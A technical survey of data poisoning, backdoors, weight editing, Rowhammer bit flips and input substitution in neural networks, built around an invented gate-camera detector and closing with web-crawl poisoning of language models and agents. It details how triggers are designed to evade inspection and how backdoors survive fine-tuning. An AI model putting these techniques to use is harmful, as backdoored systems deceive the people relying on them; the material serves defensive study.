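# Data poisoning, backdoors and input substitution in neural-network systems

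## Mapping the system and the places an attacker can reach

An attacker can make a neural network give wrong answers through data poisoning or input substitution. In data poisoning, the attacker alters or adds training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Often the aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern, a phrase, an object or a circumstance. In input substitution, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and replaces or alters data on its way from the sensor to the model.

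Machine-learning researchers do most of the work on poisoning, although the first known cases, from 2006, corrupted the automatically generated signatures that security software used to recognise computer worms. Substitution usually means gaining access to a cable or a computer, so it falls under ordinary computer security. Someone who has to secure a working system needs a single map that shows both attacks.

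### Training and inference

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its basic unit is the neuron, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines as a function σ(w·x + b). The neuron multiplies each input number x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds a bias b and passes the total through a fixed function σ. A common σ keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In an image detector, the first layer takes in pixel values and the last produces scores, such as 0.93 for "person". The weights and biases, often millions of them, determine how the network responds to any input. From here on, "weights" means both.

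Training sets a network's weights using examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the answer the network should give. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the steps. The network first makes a prediction, and a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Finally, the training algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if raising one weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.002, the gradient for that weight is 0.2, and with a step size of 0.1 the update lowers the weight by 0.02. Engineers repeat these steps on small random batches of examples until the loss stops falling.

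Nobody tells the network what a person looks like. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* that networks find patterns in data, and people only afterwards recognise some of those patterns as features. A network can learn any pattern that predicts the label, including one that an attacker put in the data.

Engineers then test the network on evaluation data, which are examples it has not seen, and deploy it. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference, and in an ordinary deployment the weights no longer change. A good test score predicts good performance only if the training examples and the later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, an assumption Petersen and Zech state explicitly. An attacker can break this assumption by changing what goes into the training set, which is called poisoning, or by changing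 the inputs that arrive during operation.

### One frame at the gate

Suppose an industrial site has a camera on a pole above its gate, which nobody should come through at night. The camera sends ten frames a second over a network cable to a small computer in the guardhouse. The computer runs a detector, a neural network that draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. If a score passes 0.5 in three consecutive frames, an alarm sounds at the guard's desk. The installer downloaded a free detector from the internet and trained it further on 20,000 pictures of the gate, which an outside firm had labelled. This is a common arrangement, though the site and the numbers are invented.

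Each frame starts as light from the scene, which passes through the lens and falls on the sensor, a chip that turns light into numbers. Electronics in the camera correct the colours and compress the picture. The link, here the cable, carries it to the computer in the guardhouse. The driver, the software that handles communication with the camera, receives the data and places them in memory. Preprocessing crops and resizes the picture and rescales its pixel values to match the training pictures. The model then computes boxes and scores. A final piece of software compares the scores with the threshold and switches on the alarm if a score is high enough.

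Everything between the scene and the model (sensor, link, driver, memory and preprocessing) is the input path.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) document the path from camera to motors on small robot cars. The camera delivers 30 colour frames a second at 640 × 480 pixels. Software keeps the bottom half of each frame, shrinks it to 224 × 224 pixels and normalises the values. The network then predicts a point on the road ahead, and further software clips that prediction to a valid range and turns it into motor commands.

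Preprocessing reduces the image to about a sixth of the pixels the camera captured and removes any pattern taped to a wall in the upper half of the view. This kind of preprocessing makes it harder to attack from in front of the lens. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that forecast how a scene will develop, also distinguishes attacks through the sensor, which have to survive capture and preprocessing, from attacks with direct access to the model's input buffer, which skip both.

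A second path comes earlier in time. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as data collection, preprocessing, training and evaluation. For the gate, this path starts with the pictures used to train the free detector, continues through the labelling firm and the installer's training run, and ends when the installer copies the weights file to the guardhouse.

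### Where each attack enters

Five attacks cover both paths. They differ in what the attacker must control and at what moment.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | When | At the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Some training pictures or their labels | Before or during training | Someone slips doctored pictures into the 20,000 |
| Altered weights | The model file, or the memory that holds it | After training | Someone swaps the file on the guardhouse computer |
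| Adversarial example | Part of the scene, or the pixel values | During operation | An intruder wears a printed pattern that the detector misreads |
| Input substitution | A point on the input path | During operation | The model receives last night's recording of an empty gate |
| Output tampering | The result after it leaves the model | During operation | A program deletes "person" before the alarm software reads it |

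How hard poisoning is depends on whose data the attacker targets. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) places it among the attacks that generally need privileged access to a data or model pipeline. Zhao and colleagues describe easier ways in through open datasets, pictures that developers scrape from the web, and outside data vendors. Both descriptions apply to the gate, because the 20,000 site pictures are on a private disk but the pictures used to train the free detector may have come from anywhere.

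*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at test time. Someone has to plant the trigger during training and then show it to the camera, perhaps months later. Showing it may be easy if the trigger is something a person can wear, such as a particular hat.

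An attacker can also produce the same backdoor by altering the weights, which leaves no trace in the training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who edit a published checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and others who flip bits in the memory of the machine running the model. In one experiment it surveys, flipping a single bit was enough. A related attack leaves the weights unchanged and alters the program around them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models inside phones and other devices, describes DeepPayload, a technique that adds a trigger and a malicious response to a model its developer has already compiled and shipped. The installer cannot catch any of these attacks by screening the 20,000 pictures, however carefully.

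An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err without any change to its training. From outside, it can look much like a backdoor. With either attack, a person with an odd pattern on their jacket can walk past a detector without being detected. A backdoor trigger works because someone prepared the model to respond to it, whereas an adversarial pattern exploits a weakness that exists even in a model nobody has tampered with, and the attacker has to search for it. A single recorded frame usually won't show which attack occurred.

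An attack can use both an adversarial example and input substitution. Nguyen and colleagues inserted their adversarial changes just before the model, after cropping and normalisation, so the model received pixels that no camera had produced. The changes made the input an adversarial example, and inserting them at that point was input substitution. The defender needs to distinguish the two because a more robust model helps against the changes, while a protected input path helps against their insertion.

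Biometric standards also treat attacks through the scene separately from attacks on the input path. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) lists nine attack points on a biometric recognition system, from data capture to the final decision. Showing a photograph or a mask to the camera is a presentation attack, which ISO/IEC 30107 covers. Feeding false images in behind the camera is an injection attack, which a separate European specification, edited by Carta, covers. Injection avoids the loss of quality that comes from filming a screen, and it bypasses software meant to detect them. At the gate, hanging a large photograph of the empty road in front of the lens is an attack through the scene, because the sensor correctly captures the photograph, while playing a recording into the cable is input substitution.

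An attacker may not need to know anything about a model to substitute its inputs. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites a study of 320 mobile apps built on ML Kit, Google's machine-learning toolkit for phones. The attackers added code that changed image parameters during preprocessing, and succeeded against 261 of the apps (81.56%) without having to learn how any of the models worked.

Output tampering is even cruder. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the steering values with a fixed or random target after the network had computed them. The model's own output was correct every time, so no test of the model would have detected the attack.

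Host compromise, meaning unauthorised control of the computer or local network on which the model runs, gives an attacker access to several of these points at once. An intruder with full control of the guardhouse computer can reach the driver, the frames in memory, the preprocessing code, the weights file and the alarm signal. An intruder who controls only the local network can reach much less, mainly the link. Neither kind of control gives access to the scene outside or last year's training set.

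The main defences of the input path protect different parts of it. Sensor signing attaches a cryptographic signature to data inside the sensor device, so that later changes can be detected. An attacker could still replay last night's camera frames with their valid signatures, so the system also needs freshness, which is proof that the data was captured now. A computer under an intruder's control might skip these checks. Attestation therefore provides cryptographic evidence of which software a device is running.

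### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two measures describe a model with a backdoor. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Abbasi and colleagues define attack success rate as the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when a test input contains the trigger. For detectors, they widen the definition to any misbehaviour the attacker wanted, such as failing to detect a person.

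Suppose the installer tests the gate detector by asking of each picture whether it reports a person or not. These are invented counts for a model with a backdoor that hides people:

| Test pictures | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no trigger | 500 | 490 | 10 |
| Nobody, no trigger | 500 | 490 | 10 |
| Person with the trigger | 200 | 10 | 190 |

Clean accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. The attack success rate is 190 out of 200, or 95%. A tester who saw only the first two rows would have no reason to suspect the third. Even if two triggered pictures had been included in the clean set by accident, clean accuracy would have changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

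The detector misses 2% of people without any trigger, so about 4 of the 190 misses counted in the second figure would probably have happened anyway. The choice of test pictures also matters. Abbasi and colleagues' formula for classifiers uses the whole test set, including inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, which can count as successes even if the trigger has no effect. The gate test avoids this by using only pictures with a person in them.

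Anyone with a set of labelled pictures can measure clean accuracy, but measuring attack success rate requires the trigger, which the buyer of a suspect model does not have. Trigger inversion is an attempt to work around this problem by searching the model for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor.

Both measures also describe only the model, but the guard relies on the alarm, so the rate that matters is the one measured at the alarm. The gate's alarm needs three detections in a row. If the detector reports a triggered person in only 5% of frames, and if frames were independent, it would detect the person in all three frames of a given run about once in 8,000 tries. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would be different. The alarm rule helps the attacker here, but the rest of a system can also make an attack less effective. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which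 attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system, with its tracking, planning and control.

### Threat models

A threat model describes the goals, knowledge and access of the attackers a defender expects to face. Without one, the defender can't judge whether a camera is secure.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by what the attack damages. Making the detector miss an intruder violates its integrity, overloading the guardhouse computer until it stops responding attacks its availability, and using the model to work out whose pictures it was trained on breaches privacy. They also sort attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send inputs and read answers,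 and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. White-box assumptions are useful for testing against the worst case, but Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical.

Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical access (to the scene or an exposed sensor), remote access (to signals and communicated data) and privileged access (to stored data, weights or software). They sensibly judge each attack by the access it needs rather than assuming one adversary who has everything. A thief who knows only that there is a camera, and can only stand in front of it, might try a printed pattern but cannot replay a recording into the cable. An intruder who already controls the guardhouse computer could copy the model and compute a white-box adversarial example, or more simply play the recording.

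Published results depend heavily on where the threat model starts. Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who has already broken in, has full knowledge of the model, and can intercept network traffic and alter software, but not hardware. Their experiments can therefore show how much harm follows a host compromise, but not how likely one is. The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This is a reasonable way to divide the subject between documents, but it works poorly for the person responsible for the gate, because a threat model drawn from the NIST taxonomy alone would cover the pictures, the labels and the model but omit the computer in the guardhouse.

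## Understanding how poisoned data creates a backdoor

### The first experiments, in 2017

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with attackers who never touch the running system. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside firm to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it scores well enough on the user's test images. The firm can do anything during training, but the weights it delivers must fit the architecture the user specified.

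A dishonest firm that was free to choose the design could build one network to do the job and another to detect the trigger, then add a final layer that switches between them. Gu and colleagues tested whether a single ordinary network could learn to do both. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added copies of some digits with a wrong label and one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean picture. The trained network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than without the poisoned data, and it gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of the digits with the bright pixel. Adding a larger share of poisoned digits raised the error on clean ones, so an attacker has a reason to use few.

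They then studied road signs, using a detector and 8,612 photographs of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of the stop-sign photographs and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They did this with three different triggers.

| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
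|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A user who looked only at average accuracy would probably have accepted all three poisoned networks. But accuracy on the speed-limit class fell by 12 points in the network with the bomb trigger, and a user who checked each class separately might have asked why.

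Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They tried only one sign, so the test shows that a paper trigger can work but not how often. In the last layer that extracts visual features, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

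Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considered an attacker who doesn't control training. This attacker knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add a few labelled pictures, as a dishonest employee of the gate's labelling firm could. The paper tested the attack on a face-recognition system, using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Five slightly noisy copies of one face photograph, labelled with somebody else's name, were enough to make the system misidentify that photograph every time in each of ten trials. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without the poison.

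The backdoor made with five poisoned examples responds to one photograph and near-copies of it, so the model has done little more than memorise a picture. A trigger that works for any face needed more poisoned examples. When 57 pictures of people with sunglasses drawn on were included in the training data, making up less than one picture in 10,000, the model gave the attacker's chosen name to about 90% of the test faces wearing the same sunglasses.

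### Why ordinary training produces a backdoor

The person who trains on poisoned data does nothing unusual. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum with two parts:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(x′), t) over the poisoned examples

Here f is the network, L is the loss function, x is a clean picture with its correct label y, and x′ is a picture that contains the trigger and has the attacker's label t. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the whole sum small, without distinguishing between its two parts. A network that uses the trigger can do well on both parts, while one that ignored it would do badly on the second because it couldn't give different answers to stop signs that otherwise look alike.

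A model with two inputs can illustrate this numerically. Let x₁ be the real evidence about a sign, −1 for a stop sign and +1 for a speed-limit sign. Let x₂ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, so x₂ is 0 in all the clean data. The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs "speed limit" if the score is positive and "stop" if it is negative. The table compares a clean model with weights (2, 0) to a backdoored model with weights (2, 4).

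| Sign | x₁ | x₂ | Score with weights (2, 0) | Score with weights (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Speed limit | +1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Stop with trigger | −1 | 1 | −2 | +2 |

On clean signs the two models give identical scores, not just identical answers.

The gradient explains how training gets from the first model to the second. In this model, the gradient for a weight is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, multiplied by that weight's input. For w₂ that input is x₂, which is 0 for every clean example, so only poisoned examples change w₂.

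The usual loss for a two-way choice is ln(1 + e^(−s)) for an example with score s and the label "speed limit". A triggered stop sign with that label starts at a score of −2, where the slope is about −0.88. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.5 and batches of 10 examples, each poisoned example raises w₂ by about 0.5 × 0.88 / 10 = 0.044 at first. Twenty of them raise it by a little under 0.88 in one pass through the data. As w₂ grows, the poisoned examples' scores rise and each example raises w₂ by less. At w₂ = 4, the slope is only about −0.12.

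The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this calculation. The 20 poisoned examples are about 2% of the data if there are 1,000 clean examples and about 0.02% if there are 100,000, but they push w₂ by the same amount in each pass. With batch size, learning rate and number of passes fixed, the total push depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

Each poisoned example also pulls down w₁, the weight on the real evidence, with a strength of 0.88, while each clean example pulls it up with a strength of 0.12. With 20 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, the total pull is about 18 downward and 119 upward. The poisoned examples therefore don't drive w₁ down, and the model stays accurate on clean inputs.

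The toy model is only an illustration and doesn't prove that deep networks behave the same way. Even in the toy model, the result depends on the training schedule. If training stops after a fixed number of batches, a larger clean set leaves fewer poisoned examples among those batches, so their share matters. With weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, more clean data also helps the defender, because each additional clean batch shrinks w₂ and adds nothing to it. A deep network also has no weight that responds only to the trigger. Clean pictures contain yellow squares and sunglasses too, and training on them changes the same weights. In one experiment on language models, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at several model sizes, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but *Phantom Transfer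 and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports results that complicate that reading.

### When a single poisoned example is enough

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) prove that one poisoned example can plant a backdoor in simple models, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. Earlier proofs for a single example assumed that the attacker knew all the training data.

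The attacker knows the number n of training examples and an upper limit R on the length of an input (treating its numbers as the coordinates of an arrow). The attacker also knows the model's design and range of outputs, and the training algorithm, including its setting C, which controls how heavily training errors count relative to keeping the weights small. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one training example at distance r along it, with the desired label. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker adds a multiple of that example to an input.

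A random direction works because of how space behaves in many dimensions. Among inputs with thousands of numbers, a randomly chosen arrow is almost perpendicular to nearly every other arrow. Let τ be a bound on how far the poisoned example departs from being perpendicular to any training example, measured as the cosine of the angle between them. For a linear classifier, which like the toy model adds up weighted inputs and looks at the sign, one example is enough with high probability if

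r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

The clean examples together can counteract the poison by at most nτR. This term grows with n, so a larger clean dataset requires a longer poisoned example. That protects only against attackers who have to keep the poison looking ordinary.

The protection disappears if the clean data do not vary along the attacker's direction. Then τ is 0 and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not include n. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that in this case the poisoned and clean classifiers behave identically on all clean data, just as weights (2, 4) and (2, 0) do. Such a direction could be a pixel that is always black, like one in the corner of the MNIST digit images, or a table column that never changes. They also cite a related result by Manoj and Blum that a backdoor needs spare capacity, meaning the model must be able to learn more than its proper task requires.

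The theorem for linear regression, where the model predicts a number, assumes the attacker can also query the finished model. The assumptions for neural networks are much stronger: the networks have no biases and very wide layers, training moves the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values, and the attacker knows how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example. The detector at the gate would not meet these conditions.

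Peinemann and colleagues also ran the attack on seven standard datasets. For classification, one poisoned example gave a 100% attack success rate on both linear models and small networks, with at most a modest loss of clean accuracy. One of the datasets was CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 small photographs they sorted into vehicles and animals. The poisoned example for CIFAR-10 was no longer than a clean image, but the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. An attacker probably couldn't show such a trigger to a camera and would have to insert it behind the lens. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study whether a data filter would catch the poison. The result rules out the idea that a small enough share of bad data must be harmless, but it gives no reason to think that one doctored photograph would backdoor the gate.

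### What each kind of trigger costs the attacker

Attackers have to consider detection as well as the number of poisoned examples. Someone may inspect the training images, test the finished model or monitor the camera input. Each trigger design evades some of these checks but has drawbacks.

| Design | What the attacker needs | Check it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch with a wrong label | The ability to edit some pictures and their labels | Measuring clean accuracy |
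| Physical object | Training pictures that show the object, often real photographs | Looking for artificial patterns or tampering in the camera's frames |
| Clean-label poison | Pictures altered so that the model finds them hard | Comparing each label with its picture |
| Input-specific trigger | Control of training, and a new pattern for each input | Searching for one pattern that works on every input |

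The designs can overlap. "Clean-label" describes how the attacker poisons the data, and such an attack can still use a patch or an object as its trigger.

**Fixed patches.** A fixed patch is easy to add, but a person who looks at the poisoned picture sees a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Chen and colleagues made the patch harder to notice by blending it into the training pictures at low strength, then using it at a higher strength in the attack. When they mixed a pattern of random dots into 115 training pictures at 20% strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the pattern shown at 50%. Disguising the patch can mean that more poisoned pictures are needed. When they drew large black-framed glasses onto faces at 20% strength, 57 pictures gave a success rate of only 7.25%, and it took 577 to pass 90% with every pair of glasses they tried. Purple sunglasses, which cover more of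 the face, took only 57 pictures to pass 90%. A simple filter that discarded the 5% of training images furthest from the average image removed none of the poison in the two attacks they tested it on.

Another weakness of a fixed patch is that trigger inversion can search for it after training, because the same small pattern works on every picture. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that such searches look for the smallest patch that changes the model's answer on every picture, so they cannot find triggers that are physical objects or features of the scene.

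**Physical objects.** An attacker who will stand in front of a camera would naturally use an object as the trigger, but training on a digital drawing of it may not be enough. Chen and colleagues tested real glasses on five friends, each photographed from five angles. They trained on photographs of four people plus some digitally edited faces, and tested on the fifth. With sunglasses, the attack reached a 100% success rate for two of the five people after 40 poisoned pictures, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. Reading glasses worked less well.

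*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) illustrates the labour involved in using physical objects as triggers. The researchers used seven triggers, including a bandana, clip-on earrings and a piece of white tape, and took at least 144 photographs of each volunteer with the triggers. They assumed that an attacker could photograph people from the dataset wearing the trigger and could also poison every class. Abbasi and colleagues add that physical triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

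The closest match to the gate is *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), in which a T-shirt from a market is the trigger and the detector draws no box around the person wearing it. The researchers planted the backdoor in four widely used detectors, both by poisoning outsourced training and through a pretrained model. They filmed 19 videos, about 11,800 frames in total, and found that the backdoor still worked as the wearer moved, turned, changed distance and stood in different light. *TransCAB* (2022) also uses a T-shirt but leaves the training pictures correctly annotated. It notes that making a model miss a person is harder than making it mislabel something.

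A guard who looked at the frame would see a person in a T-shirt. Sensor signing would not expose the attack, because the camera did capture that scene. Using an ordinary shirt is risky for the attacker because other people own it. If the detector keeps missing a delivery driver who wears the same shirt, someone may become suspicious.

Clean-label attacks defeat the natural way to catch poison, which is to check labels against pictures. The attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. In the road-sign case, the attacker adds a yellow square to pictures of speed-limit signs and keeps the correct label, "speed limit". *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) extends the idea to training sets enlarged with AI-generated pictures, and hides the trigger in the image generator's internal representation.

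The toy model shows why the simple version works badly. A speed-limit sign with the trigger already scores +2 on the real evidence alone, so the model classifies it correctly without using the trigger. The sign therefore pushes on w₂ with a strength of only 0.12, compared with 0.88 for a mislabelled stop sign. If the attacker could blur the real evidence until x₁ was 0, the push would rise to 0.5.

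*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) does much the same with real images, by making the poisoned pictures hard to classify before adding the trigger. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes the two methods. One uses an image generator to blend the picture partly into another, far enough to weaken its distinguishing features but not so far that a person would dispute the label. The other adds adversarial changes. Both gave much higher success rates than stamping the trigger on unaltered pictures. The researchers also measured the model's loss on the poisoned pictures with the trigger removed. It stayed high throughout training, so the model was relying on the trigger to classify them.

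A person who knows to look for the trigger in these attacks can still see it. Later methods hide the trigger too, until the attacker uses it. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods and divides them by whether the poisoned pictures contain the trigger. If they don't, a reviewer could study every training picture without finding a wrong label or a suspicious pattern.

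**Input-specific triggers.** In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a second network generates a different trigger for each image. A trigger made for one image does nothing on another. The attack succeeded on nearly 100% of triggered images and got past three well-known defences, which all rely on one pattern working on every image.

This design would be awkward at the gate because the pattern depends on the picture. The attacker would have to compute it from the current frame and add it before the frame reached the model, so it couldn't be printed on a shirt in advance. An attacker with that much access to the input path would find it simpler to play a recording.

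### Planting a backdoor without poisoned data

A backdoor is a property of the weights, and poisoned data are only one way of setting them. In the toy model, an attacker who can change a weight from 0 to 4 does not need poisoned examples. Neither does an attacker who can alter the installer's free detector, the weights file or the memory of the guardhouse computer.

#### Altered pretrained models

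Many vision systems reuse an encoder, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of features. Developers download one and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own pictures. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this. They took a backdoored network for American traffic signs, kept its feature-extracting layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for an equivalent network built without the backdoor. With the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6% while the other network still scored 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in weakened form. The researchers also tried strengthening the neurons that responded to the trigger before the model was released. This lowered accuracy to 45.1% with the trigger and to 68.3% on clean signs.

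That experiment left the feature-extracting layers frozen. Retraining every layer tends to remove older backdoors, and it cut the success rate of one well-known attack from 99% to 0%. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) presents a backdoor that fine-tuning activates instead. The released encoder behaves normally, even when the trigger is present, until the victim fine-tunes it on clean data.

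The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on stand-in data, to imitate what a future user will do, and looks for a trigger that works in these copies but not in the original. The attacker then trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together, trains it again to suppress the malicious answer, and publishes it. With ResNet-50, a common image network, and a set of aerial photographs, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time after the backdoor training, 0.01% after the suppression training, and 87% after the victim had fine-tuned the network on clean pictures.

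Jin and colleagues think the backdoor comes back because the encoder learned it alongside the proper task, using the same internal features, so further training on the task doesn't erase it. Their data partly support this. The backdoor tended to succeed more often after fine-tuning in encoders that had learned the task better before release (a correlation of 0.54). But a rival attack's success rate stayed below 20%, even though its encoder had also learned the task fairly well, and fine-tuning largely erased the effect when Jin and colleagues replaced their specially searched trigger with simpler patterns.

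The attacker also has to guess what the model will be used for. A backdoor prepared for photographs of house numbers succeeded only 0.04% of the time when the victim fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits. This rate counts only pictures whose classification the trigger changes to the attacker's target. The usual formula can give much higher rates. On tissue slides with two classes, one older attack scored 57% by that formula and under 2% by the stricter count.

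The installer at the gate therefore has to test the free detector again after it has been fine-tuned. Testing it as downloaded is not enough, because even a tester who had the right trigger would see nothing wrong. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against the attack. Only one dealt with it reliably, and that defence works on only one family of models.

#### Edited weights

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted backdoors by changing weights directly, with no poisoned data and no training. They relied on the spare capacity that trained networks usually have. Some neurons can be switched off with no loss of accuracy, and some of these respond slightly to the trigger. Hong and colleagues amplified that response until triggered and clean pictures produced clearly different values, then connected the neurons to the answer they wanted.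 They needed only a small sample of similar pictures to find suitable neurons. Across four datasets, the backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

Where a trigger works depends on which parts of the picture the model uses. For example, triggers in the corner of the picture did not work on one face recogniser, because the corners of its training images never contained any part of a face. The attack had to use a watermark across the image instead.

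Editing a network's weights directly gives an attacker more freedom than poisoning its training data, because the attacker can choose values that a particular defence will not detect instead of relying on whatever weights training produces. Hong and colleagues argue that there can be no complete defence against this, just as no tool can find and remove every piece of malicious code from a program. They suggest that outside trainers should supply a cryptographic proof that they carried out the agreed training.

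#### Bits flipped in memory

An attacker can also change a model's weights while the model is running. The usual method is Rowhammer, which exploits a flaw in common memory chips. A program that repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits that it has no permission to change. Flipping a single bit can multiply a weight's value many times over.

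On paper, creating a backdoor by flipping bits looks easy. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, list earlier designs that needed 84 bit flips, then 12, then one. Abbasi and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker first trains and distributes a model that behaves well but is one bit flip away from having a backdoor.

The attack is harder on real memory chips. Tol, Islam and colleagues carried out the first complete attack of this kind on actual hardware, described in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021). They found that vulnerable cells are rare, scattered and different on every device. Roy and colleagues put the share of vulnerable cells at about 0.05%, so the bit an attacker wants to flip probably won't flip. Hammering also flips other bits nearby, which can ruin the backdoor or the whole model.

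Roy and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure. They first mapped which bits flip on a given chip, then arranged the model's weights in memory so that all the flips together, including the unwanted ones, produced a backdoor. In tests on three memory chips and two small image classifiers, the attack's success rates were close to 90%, and accuracy on clean images was above 83%. Such classifiers usually score around 90% or better on the same images, so a defender who monitored accuracy during operation might notice the drop.

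Their attacker needs a copy of the model, time to study the chip and the ability to run an ordinary program on the same machine. That is plausible on a shared cloud server but less so in the guardhouse, where nobody else should be running programs. An intruder with full control of the guardhouse computer could skip Rowhammer and overwrite the weights in memory directly. Both methods leave the file on disk unchanged, so comparing it with a trusted copy would not reveal the tampering.

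## Estimating the risk in language models and agents

An attacker may be able to poison a language model just by publishing text on the web, whereas to poison the gate detector they have to get pictures into a private folder or get hired by a labelling firm.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant, often in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Developers can choose the post-training data with some care, but there is too much pretraining text for anyone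 to read through.

A backdoor can also cause a wider range of damage in a language model than in an object detector, which can only draw the wrong boxes. A backdoored language model can write whatever the attacker chose, including code with a security hole, and an agent (a language model connected to tools) can run commands or send files. Because the trigger is usually text, the attacker can sometimes deliver it remotely, in a web page or document that the agent reads.

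### How poison gets into a web crawl

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

One poisoning attack uses expired domain names. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures later from whoever owns the addresses by then. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% (about 40,000 pictures) of LAION-400M, a popular dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They bought a few domains from each of several datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

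An attacker of this kind can change a picture but not its caption, so the researchers looked for captions that already suited their purpose. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified the chosen picture. The attack targeted a single picture and used no trigger, but it needed far fewer images than $60 would buy.

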